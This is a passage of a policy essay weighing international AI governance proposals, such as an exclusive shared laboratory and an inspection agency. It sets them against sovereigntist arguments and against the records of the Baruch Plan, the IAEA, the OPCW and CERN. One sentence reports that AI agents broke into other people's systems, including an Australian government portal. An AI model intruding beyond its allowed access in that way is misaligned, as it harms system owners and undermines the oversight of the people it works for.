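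Protecting models from theft is a different problem. Chatham House notes that outside researchers may need to copy a company's model to test it thoroughly. Each copy gives thieves another opportunity, and staff from many countries give many intelligence services a way in. High security can reduce the danger, and Shamir and Negele recommend it for the gigafactories, partly because it might persuade Washington to sell Europe better chips. The comparison with virus laboratories is only partly reassuring, because their walls and air filters are mainly meant to prevent accidents, whereas an employee could deliberately steal a model and copy it without limit. Admitting fewer countries and publishing less can make theft less likely, but the laboratory then gives up much of what people admire in CERN.

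Some critics fear that governments will fund a laboratory because it is easier than passing laws, since research brings jobs and publicity and meets less opposition than regulation. Chatham House adds that purely technical fixes cannot deal with harms that appear only when people use a system, and treats a laboratory as a complement to regulation. The two can coexist, as they do in the EU, which has both the AI Act and computing programmes. But a government that part-owns a frontier laboratory also has to regulate it, and may not want to set a safety limit that its own model would not meet. The IAEA has a similar double role.

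### Power in one place

An exclusive laboratory would put the most capable AI in the world under one management. If a faction gained control of it, nobody outside would have a comparable system to resist it with. Honest mistakes would also be dangerous, because a monopoly that misunderstood its own models might have no competent outsider to correct it. Today, one company's researchers can find faults in another's methods.

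Supporters answer that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies under two governments, and that a shared laboratory would at least give other countries a vote. The strength of this answer depends on what would happen without the laboratory. If several developers would otherwise remain at similar levels of capability, each would limit what the others could do, and merging them would remove that check. If one company is about to gain a large and permanent lead, shared ownership would spread power more widely than leaving that company alone. RAND, in eight scenarios for the development of AGI, likewise describes how both centralised and decentralised development could turn out well or badly for the United States. The objection that a shared laboratory would concentrate power does not apply to a catch-up laboratory, which would add a centre of power. Reducing the number of competitors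 and preventing a concentration of power are both reasonable aims, but they call for opposite policies.

Much would depend on the voting rules. Suppose an exclusive laboratory had 20 members with one vote each. Under CERN's usual simple majority, 11 members could use the AI against the interests of the other nine. Unanimity would prevent that, but then a single member could block a decision to shut down a dangerous system. It would be safer to let a few members stop a project but require approval from nearly all of them to release or use a powerful model. Such a rule would often leave valuable technology unused, and the members that had given up the most to join would have the strongest reason to leave.

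The host country could also break the laboratory's rules by sending in soldiers to seize it. Unlike CERN's collider, a frontier model has military uses, and a government that seized one could put it to work almost at once. The members could spread data centres across several countries so that nobody could take all the computing power, but a thief would need only one copy of the model. The host government's promise not to seize the laboratory would therefore matter more than any voting rule, and the most likely host for an exclusive laboratory is one of the two countries that the others most want to restrain.

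## How sovereigntists answer

A host government with soldiers nearby could ignore a shared laboratory's voting rules, whatever they were. Sovereigntists think every international body has this weakness. In a crisis someone has to command the people with guns, and sovereigntists want that person to answer to voters. They developed this argument long before anyone proposed an AI agency.

### Who decides in a crisis

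In *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000), the American lawyer John Bolton divided American foreign policy thinkers into "Americanists" and "Globalists". He counted himself an Americanist and complained that his side had slept while the Globalists advanced in human rights, labour, health, the environment and military affairs. He thought the United States was losing popular sovereignty and constitutional government at home, and freedom of action abroad. Bolton later became ambassador to the United Nations and wrote a book on Barack Obama's foreign policy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that disputes his view, quotes his warning in that book against ceding sovereignty to "institutions that other nations will also influence".

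Bolton also described treaties as political obligations that do not legally bind the states that sign them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2006). This is hard to reconcile with his alarm about sovereignty, because a non-binding treaty takes little of it away. He could answer that American judges and officials would treat treaties as binding anyway.

The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin (2005) makes a more careful argument in *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*. He accepts that states can restrict their own freedom to make war, as they have done for centuries through alliances and pledges of neutrality. He objects to giving an international authority the exclusive and final say over when such a promise applies and when new circumstances have ended it. One of his examples is the 1991 truce, which required Iraq to dismantle its weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors verify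 that it had. By 2002, Rabkin writes, even the UN inspectors agreed that Iraq had not met the verification requirement. Governments disagreed about the remedy and about whether the Security Council alone could choose it.

Rabkin sees sovereignty as mostly about force. Only a government may imprison people or send armed men against those who resist the law, and the original point of sovereignty was to bring that power under constitutional control. Earlier advocates of world government accepted that it would need its own force. In the 1990s, advocates of "global governance" hoped to rely on coordination instead. Rabkin thinks this seemed plausible only because they could not imagine a war.

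He also points out that people can leave open for a long time the question of who has final authority. Before the Second World War, nobody needed to know exactly how sovereign Canada and Australia were within the British Commonwealth. When the war came, both insisted on their right to withhold troops from British plans, and Ireland stayed out altogether. An AI agency's powers could remain equally vague for years, until its inspectors told a government to shut down a model that the country's army was using.

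Rabkin asks whom people would blame if the UN controlled decisions about war and failed to protect them. They could not fairly blame their own government, yet they would surely demand that it act. Similarly, if an AI agency approved a model that then caused a disaster in Ohio, voters there could remove their president but not the agency's inspectors.

In *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018), the Israeli political philosopher Yoram Hazony argues that free government depends on citizens' loyalty to one another, which leads them to accept laws they dislike without much coercion. He thinks nations can sustain this loyalty but humanity as a whole cannot, so a world government would have to rely more on force. He regards attempts to unite mankind under one law as imperial even when well-intentioned, and prefers many independent nations that try different ways of living and learn from one another's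 results.

Robert Dahl, who was not a nationalist, shared the doubt about consent. His *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) concludes that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Voters already struggle to control their own country's foreign policy, and an international body puts more layers of officials between them and the decision. Dahl wanted people to count this loss of control against such bodies, but some may still be justified. His view supports giving an AI agency narrow powers, but is only a weak reason to oppose creating one.

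### Kant, Thiel and the world state

Kant preferred many separate states to a single one that had absorbed the rest. In his view, laws grow weaker as the territory under a government expands, so he expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He contrasted the peace of such a state, which comes from sapping everyone's energies, with a peace among nations that keep competing. *Perpetual Peace* also argues that people living without law may force one another to accept a common government, but that states may not be forced into one because they already have constitutions of their own.

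Kant feared that one power would outgrow the others. He thought every ruler would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the world. His warning therefore applies at least as well to a country that used AI to dominate its rivals as to an international agency. His remedy was a league of free states, so anyone who cites him against an AI agency has to show how the agency would turn into a government.

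In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel argued that fear of catastrophe would bring a world state to power. In his religious terms, the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, would take over by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering people safety from it. AI is one of the dangers such a tyrant could invoke. To make sure that nobody built a dangerous system, a world authority would have to watch all the world's computers.

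The argument does not depend on the theology. If a danger could end humanity, almost any measure against it seems justified. A measure that leaves out one country may fail, so it has to cover them all. And since the danger never quite goes away, it is never safe to take the power back.

Douthat pointed out that Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, and that a world tyrant might want such tools. This is a fair challenge to Thiel, but it doesn't refute the argument. If anything, it supports the premise that the technology for watching everyone is becoming available.

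### What American officials have said about AI

The Trump administration has applied this tradition to AI more fully than any other government. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. He wanted a system based on national independence instead of "bureaucratic management", according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

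Kratsios (2026) gave his reasons at greater length in New Delhi that February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. AI governance must serve the particular needs of particular people, he said, "and so it must be local". He described the international efforts on offer as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". In his view, a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and central management in the name of safety makes "tyrannical control" more likely. As a warning, he cited nuclear power, a source of abundance that he believed the world had abandoned for decades out of fear. The Elders instead see nuclear history as an example of leaders restraining a weapon.

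Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, took a softer line in June 2026. He called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. But he said officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes. His position allows joint work on harms that have already occurred, so the remaining dispute is largely about who has authority and about hypothetical dangers.

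President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely. Two months later in Shenzhen, he admitted to Asian and Pacific leaders that "super intelligence", or SI, his preferred term for AI, had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

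News reports differ over one word in that sentence. Business Standard's headline, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), has "robust" where the other account has "globalist". If Trump said "robust", he was objecting to strict rules from anyone, including Congress. "Globalist" fits better with his September speech, and would make his objection mainly about who writes the rules.

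These speeches and the older theory contain four independent claims: that a global body for AI would lack consent, that it would lack competence, that rivals would capture or ignore it, and that nobody could remove it if it became oppressive.

### Consent

Internationalists usually reply that signing a treaty is itself an act of sovereignty. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, argue that the power to make binding agreements is one of the most important parts of a state's legal sovereignty. A state gives up some discretion at home and in return gains influence over foreign policies that affect its citizens. A country that refused all such exchanges would restrict its own voters' choices. Kenyans cannot vote in California, where companies build many of the models Kenyans use, and a treaty is one of the few ways their government could get a say.

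This answers Bolton better than it answers Rabkin, who never denied that states can sign treaties. He would ask what happens when the body a treaty creates later interprets it in ways no parliament approved. According to an Independent Institute review of his book *Law without Nations?*, he complains that advocates of global governance leave out a legislature's power to decide its own state's law.

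The worry is stronger for AI than for many other subjects. A treaty's ban on a chemical can stand unchanged for decades, but a compute threshold would need constant revision as training became cheaper. Parliaments would therefore be approving a procedure for setting limits without knowing the limits. Treaty drafters can reduce this problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for instance, lets a state give notice that it will not follow a particular standard. An AI treaty could do the same, or could expire unless parliaments renewed it, but either provision would make the agreement easier to escape.

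Keohane and his co-authors also think critics compare international bodies with an idealised version of democracy at home. In real democracies, small groups with a lot at stake often prevail over a public whose interest is spread thin, uncertain or far in the future. Democracies deal with this by giving some decisions to courts and central banks, and they think international commitments can help in the same way. The same imbalance exists in AI, where a few companies gain a great deal from light rules while the possible harm falls on everyone at some unknown date.

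The comparison with central banks is less apt in one respect, because a parliament can usually change its central bank's legal powers by itself, but to change an AI agency's rules it would have to persuade other governments, or leave. Keohane and colleagues come close to Dahl's view when they accept that some international bodies damage democracy and say states should put up with those only when the benefits clearly outweigh the damage.

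### Competence

Kratsios's remark that governance must be local is convincing for many uses of AI, since officials in Geneva are unlikely to know whether a tutoring program suits schools in Bihar. It is much less convincing for the dangers an inspection agency would deal with. A model that helps someone design a pathogen is about as dangerous in one country as in another, and local knowledge adds little.

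A better version of the claim is that diplomacy is too slow, since diplomats take years to agree on a text while the leading models change every few months. Internationalists can reply that a technical staff could make decisions quickly under rules that diplomats had agreed once. But the more freedom the staff have to keep up with the technology, the less anybody has consented to what they do.

The competence of national governments matters too. The United States dropped its own reporting rule for large training runs after fifteen months. In Rabkin's Iraq example, the coalition acted on its own judgment, invaded in 2003, and found no stockpiles of the weapons it had gone to war over. One case does not show that international inspectors judge better than governments, but the sovereigntist has to compare the two, and the speeches list only the faults of the international side.

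### Capture and cheating

American officials fear that rivals would turn a global body against the United States. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained of vague "codes of conduct" and of Chinese companies that tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership in AI. There is evidence for such fears outside AI too. The American Interest's *The Paradox of International Action* (2006) notes that Libya, then a dictatorship, chaired the UN Human Rights Commission in 2003.

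The other half of the claim is that rivals would sign the rules and ignore them. China could ignore such a body and still find it a useful weapon if the rules constrain only the countries that obey them. The United States has a free press, independent courts and employees who talk to journalists, so a secret training run there would probably become public.

With the same invented payoffs as before, cheating is worth 10 − 40*de*, where *d* is the chance that inspectors detect a breach and *e* is the chance that others punish it. Suppose *e* is 0.5 for both countries, but *d* is 0.9 in the open country and 0.3 in the closed one. Cheating is then worth −8 to the open country, which complies, and 4 to the closed one, which cheats. The treaty restrains only the open country, which would have done better not to sign.

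Internationalists can use the same numbers. The closed country starts to comply once *d* there rises above 0.5, and an inspection agency exists to raise it. Without one, *d* depends on what spies and satellites can detect. So the argument from cheating counts against a treaty with weak inspection but supports one with strong inspection, if engineers can supply the methods and China lets the inspectors in. Sovereigntists doubt that China would, and many of them would not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres either.

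Governments can design voting rules to prevent capture, but a state that stays away has no part in designing them. The AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a policy, but CSIS observes that Kratsios's approach was to shrink the role of such bodies rather than lead them. That works if the bodies then become irrelevant. If other countries keep using them, American absence makes the predicted capture more likely.

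### A body that nobody could remove

People have overthrown many tyrannies with help from abroad, or escaped them by crossing a border, and neither would be possible under a world state. This claim is the most serious of the four because the harm might be permanent, and AI may make the danger worse than Kant supposed. He expected a universal despotism to fall apart because laws lose their force over distance, which was reasonable when orders travelled by horse. But a government whose AI systems could read every message and direct its police might control a large territory as firmly as a small one.

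Defenders of the proposals reply that nobody has proposed a world state, and that the proposals fall far short of one. Under most of them, the agency would have inspectors but no army, and would depend on its members to impose any punishment. The exclusive laboratory is the exception, because it would hold a monopoly. The argument from tyranny is strong against that proposal, and the laboratory's supporters have to answer it.

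Sovereigntists may say that an agency would grow. This is plausible for AI in particular, because the same trend that makes a fixed compute threshold ineffective would push the agency towards the surveillance Thiel describes. Much depends on whether governments would let the agency lapse once its surveillance became too intrusive, and Thiel thinks they would be too frightened to do so.

This argument and the one it opposes both depend on giving great weight to an unlikely disaster that nobody could reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 percent to 3 percent and raise the chance of a permanent tyranny from 1 percent to 2 percent. The agency is then worth having unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as catastrophe. People can dispute every figure, but they cannot consistently dismiss one danger as speculative and treat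 the other as decisive. Kratsios comes close to doing this in New Delhi. Thiel does not, because he takes the technological dangers seriously and thinks the political one gets too little attention.

This claim is also in some tension with the doubt about competence, because an organisation too clumsy to regulate AI would probably be too clumsy to rule as a tyrant. Kratsios's phrase "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice" avoids the contradiction by presenting the two outcomes as alternatives. But the argument then depends on there being no middle outcome, such as an agency that does one limited job tolerably well. Readers can check that premise against the record of existing agencies.

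### How much of this is about AI

The first of the three tests is to replace AI with climate or health. All four claims still hold after that change, so the table also lists what AI adds to each.

| Claim | Would people say it of any global body? | What AI adds | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | Yes | Limits that need constant revision | A stable limit that parliaments could approve in advance |
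| No competence | Yes | Models that change faster than diplomats can agree | Slower progress, or checks that run automatically |
| Capture or cheating by rivals | Yes, if rivals belong to it | Two hostile leaders and a technology with military uses | Inspection that works in closed countries |
| No way to remove it | Mainly of bodies with force at their command | Systems that could do the watching and policing | Capable AI in many independent hands |

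Bolton's case is general by design. He wrote in 2000 about half a dozen fields, and his argument would apply to AI unchanged. Kratsios, too, names climate and equity alongside AI safety as excuses for central management. Rabkin's theory also predates modern AI, but it applies differently to different technologies. He cares most about control over force, so his objection is weak against a body that sets rules for chatbots in schools and strong against one that inspects military systems. His case becomes stronger the more AI resembles a weapon, but so does the case for international control.

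The officials' own conduct offers some evidence on whether facts would change their conclusion. In February 2026 Kratsios spoke of speculative risks. Over the following months, AI companies reported that their agents had broken into other people's systems, including an Australian government portal, and several American industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown. The administration responded at home in June, when Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government models before release for a review of security risks, as Nextgov reported. By November he was telling foreign leaders about the technology's bad elements. But he rejected international rules throughout. This suggests that his position never depended on AI being safe, although CSIS thinks doubts about large-scale risk were part of the administration's reasoning in 2025.

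The sovereigntists' rejection of a global body seems to rest largely on a general prior belief, as does The Elders' equally steady support for one. This does not make the rejection wrong.

The administration takes mostly the same view of other international bodies. Trump has ordered officials to withdraw from several of them and cut funding for others. But neither he nor Bolton objects to international cooperation as such. In September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer a verification system using AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. He thought the UN could play a "constructive" role in it, according to Digital Watch. In a 2016 column quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, Bolton said that international bodies take many forms and that it makes no sense "to treat them interchangeably".

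One explanation for Trump's exception is national interest. The United States gave up biological weapons long ago, so verification would mostly burden others, whereas rules on frontier AI would first affect American companies. Trump has warned that global rules could hold his country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That reason is specific to AI, since it depends on the United States being ahead. Rabkin similarly argued in 2003 that Europeans praised the Security Council's authority over war because it gave them a veto on American plans. If that is a fair reason to discount their principles, it is also fair to ask how firmly Washington would defend national control of AI if Chinese companies were ahead.

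The sovereigntist case relies mainly on the speed of AI development, rivalry with China and AI's military value. The last two matter most. A slow agency might still be useful if it only had to check a few agreed limits. But if one side expects the other to cheat and gain a military advantage, neither has much reason to join.

### National rules, American exports and deals between two states

At home, the administration prefers rules for particular uses and industries, which it thinks give companies more certainty than a single law for all AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios also promised to help legislators write a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship and safeguard workers. Voters can change such rules, which answers the objection about consent, but the rules don't address a dangerous model trained in another country.

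The United States offers other countries American technology. Kratsios defines AI sovereignty as owning and using the best available systems for one's own people, and says complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country. The American AI Exports Program would sell partners chips, data centres and models that they could adapt to their own languages while keeping sensitive data at home. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the additions he announced, including a plan to include partner countries' own AI companies in the export packages, a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers, and new financing. Part of the money would come through a fund at the World Bank, an international organisation in which the United States is the largest shareholder.

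Countries that buy infrastructure from American companies have limited control over it, although Kratsios said of those companies, "They build it; it's yours". Shortly before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Business Standard. Washington may have had good security reasons, but a country that cannot decide who uses its data centres is not fully sovereign over them. It would also depend on American suppliers to replace worn-out chips. This dependence made the middle powers think of pooling their money in the first place.

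The administration has not always respected allies' choice to regulate, either. American officials have warned the European Union against regulating AI further, and Helberg said in Brussels in April 2026 that EU rules were driving American companies away. He may be right about the economics, but if AI governance must be local because peoples have different needs, Europeans are entitled to rules that Americans think foolish. Hazony's theory, which values national experiments, seems to require this.

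For dangers that cross borders, sovereigntists can turn to agreements between two governments. Kratsios hopes the spread of sovereign AI will be an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy", though he was speaking more about trade and development than arms control. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI without involving the UN, and either government could withdraw. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a good precedent, since American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites and no international agency took part. Rabkin's theory allows such a treaty because neither side gives anyone else the final say.

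Other countries would have no say in an agreement between Washington and Beijing, although they would live with the results. The two governments would still have to detect cheating and punish it. They would need much the same chip registers, power meters and site visits as an AI agency, but the inspectors would work for them.

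## The record of the institutions taken as models

The 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites lasted about thirty years. The United States withdrew in 2019 after Russia violated it, according to HCSS (2024), a Dutch security institute. In 2020 the United States also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, and Russia left a year later. Vladimir Putin suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. The agreements between two governments that some sovereigntists prefer therefore also have a mixed record.

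People mostly cite multilateral precedents for AI: a failed plan for nuclear control, two inspectorates and a physics laboratory. Their histories are easier to compare if one asks of each whether inspectors detected violations, whether anyone punished the violators, and what the great powers wanted.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US government, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They doubted that inspection alone would work, because if nations ran their own plants, inspectors would have to judge what each one was for. If only the authority could run such plants, any plant in national hands would be a violation. Supporters of an exclusive AI laboratory make much the same argument. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the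 UN that June, added that punishment for violators should be certain and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days that nations should first ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones, and that the veto should stay. Under Baruch's plan the Americans would give up their bombs last, once the controls worked. Either order required one side to trust the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether Soviet scientists were still at work. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, which produced a bomb in 1949.

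According to the historical research that Hatz reviews, the plan lost its early support because of growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. It never became a signed agreement, so its failure is not evidence about whether detection or enforcement can prevent cheating. Baruch's clause removing the veto may even have hurt the plan's chances. On paper it made punishment more likely, but Moscow relied on the veto for protection because it expected to lose votes in a UN where Washington had more allies.

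Hatz summarises a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues between the Baruch Plan and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a benefit in mutual restraint. This seems right, although Stalin might have rejected any plan, in which case the Baruch Plan's design hardly mattered.

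### The IAEA in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. Dwight Eisenhower, who proposed it in 1953, wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of the bomb. According to Röhrlich, he also wanted to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks and to draw public attention away from weapons. The controls that followed were limited to what states would accept, although more reliable ones were available.

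Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. In practice they did not look elsewhere, and Iraq took advantage of this. Its scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings, some of them on the same site that the inspectors visited. The agency reported nothing wrong. The United States, the Soviet Union and France had little wish to press the matter, since all three helped Iraq in its war with Iran.

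Detection improved only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they uncovered the enrichment programme and supervised its destruction. States later wrote some of these powers into the Additional Protocol. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He was right, but the United States wanted Saddam Hussein removed, and the coalition it led invaded that month. The same agency, using the same technology, had clearly failed at detection in Iraq before the 1991 war and clearly succeeded after it. The main difference was the access Iraq granted because it had lost that war.

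North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions, as China opposed them and the United States feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Under a 1994 agreement with Washington, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel and a promise of new reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

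Defenders of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty say that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards, a claim that appears in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. This wording makes the treaty's record look a little better than it is, because it leaves out North Korea, which withdrew before its first test. Still, no other country has withdrawn in half a century.

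Iran's case is the longest and is ongoing. An exile group revealed secret sites in 2002, inspectors investigated, and the Security Council eventually imposed sanctions. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes how the sanctions led to negotiations and to a deal, in effect from 2016, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 because the first Trump administration thought the deal gave Iran too much and verified too little. Iran then exceeded the limits in stages, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is technically close to the 90 percent used in weapons.

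On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined the campaign. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

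The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by mid-November they had missed about 17 checks. They had spent the previous quarter inspecting only Bushehr, an undamaged power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out.

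Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has reason to fear this, since the United States and Israel went to war with it again on 28 February 2026, and strikes again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and wants assurance that what it tells inspectors will stay confidential. These objections may be an excuse, but a state that expects its declarations to be used to choose targets has a reason to stop making them, and the same would be true of a government declaring its AI data centres.

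Until June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could weigh Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Enforcement then came from outside the agency, through military attacks. The attacks wrecked the known enrichment plants, and the agency no longer knew where the uranium was. Simple calculations of the risk of cheating treat the chances of detection and punishment as independent, but in Iran the punishment made later detection harder.

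The great powers disagreed throughout about what they wanted from Iran. They could disagree because it was unclear where peaceful use ends, which Röhrlich observes has been the dispute in most proliferation crises. Iran has always called its programme peaceful. The inspectors' job was therefore harder than the usual contrast with AI suggests, in which nuclear technology has a clear line between safe and dangerous uses and AI has none.

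VCDNP lists six cases of non-compliance with IAEA safeguards up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. North Korea's was the only breach exposed mainly by the IAEA's own measurements. Iraq's programme came to light as a result of the Gulf War, and exiles revealed Iran's. Romania's new government reported its predecessor's violations, Libya admitted its own after secret talks with Washington and London, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that inspectors had never seen. Inspectors thus have a poor record of discovering violations, though they did valuable work afterwards in confirming the facts. This record also doesn't count any governments that were deterred by the prospect of being caught. An AI agency would probably also depend on spies, defectors and company whistleblowers for many of its first leads.

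### Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Unlike the NPT, the convention imposes the same ban on all its members. The United States and Russia declared the world's largest stocks and destroyed them under the supervision of OPCW inspectors, and the United States finished in 2023. This is the best precedent for great powers accepting inspectors from an international body. Inspection was easier to accept because both countries wanted to be rid of ageing weapons that were dangerous to store and of little military use to them.

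Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The United States wanted the weapons gone without a war and Russia wanted to protect its ally, so they agreed on a plan to remove them. Detection and enforcement both worked for that short period, and within about a year Syria had handed over some 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

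But Syria had not declared everything. Inspectors found gaps in its account, and further attacks with sarin and chlorine followed. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of them, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The next year a majority of OPCW members bypassed Russia's veto by voting to let the organisation name culprits itself, which it did. In 2021 they suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked anything tougher, as Wasil recounts. Syria's policy changed only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors to look for what was left.

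The convention also lets any member that suspects another request a challenge inspection at twelve hours' notice. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another state is a political act, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, it imposed its own sanctions, and Wasil notes that the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations. Members of an AI agency with the right to surprise inspections might be equally reluctant to request them, especially of a country they trade with.

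### How CERN began and what it has achieved

After the Second World War, European physicists had little money for large machines, and many of their best colleagues were leaving for the United States. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi stayed, turning down a professorship in Chicago because of the military secrecy he saw there, and spent years arguing for a shared accelerator. In December 1949 a French official read out a proposal by the physicist Louis de Broglie for a multinational laboratory. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi put a resolution supporting regional laboratories to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body. Governments signed a first agreement in 1952 and the convention establishing CERN in 1953. The convention took effect in 1954.

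In an essay on the founding of CERN, Seifert argues that American officials supported the laboratory because they wanted to tie West Germany to its neighbours and to occupy Europe's physicists with research that would not lead to a bomb, which is why it had no reactors. Seifert describes the essay as a patchwork of inferences from about twenty hours of research, so its claims about motives need caution. If they are correct, CERN had the backing of a great power that was well ahead of Europe, did not need to join and saw no threat in the project. The United States is ahead of Europe in AI too, but it may be less willing to support a laboratory whose products have commercial and military value.

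Other governments had doubts. The British asked whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and Niels Bohr, who had his own plans for a Nordic centre, questioned whether research on that scale was feasible. Amaldi and Pierre Auger of UNESCO spent about two years touring Europe to win them over. The negotiation was hard even though nobody was asking governments to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

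CERN has few rules that a member would gain by breaking, so it has little need to detect violations or enforce compliance. Its record has to be judged by its science, which is excellent. Physicists there found the first evidence of weak neutral currents in 1973, and discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web to help CERN's physicists share information.

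CERN's results took a long time. American laboratories made many of the big discoveries of the 1960s and 1970s, and the first Nobel Prize for research done at CERN came in 1984, thirty years after the laboratory opened. Steady funding probably helped it catch up. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a much larger collider in Texas after about $2 billion had been spent on it, while CERN's members kept paying under their convention. A shared AI laboratory could be funded the same way, but thirty years would be too long for one that hopes to reach the frontier within a few years.

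### What happens when researchers count

Famous cases are a poor sample because people remember triumphs and disasters and forget organisations that did little good or harm. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) attempted the broadest review so far of treaties' effects, published in PNAS. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They pooled the 82 stronger studies and, to compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, converted each result to a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty.

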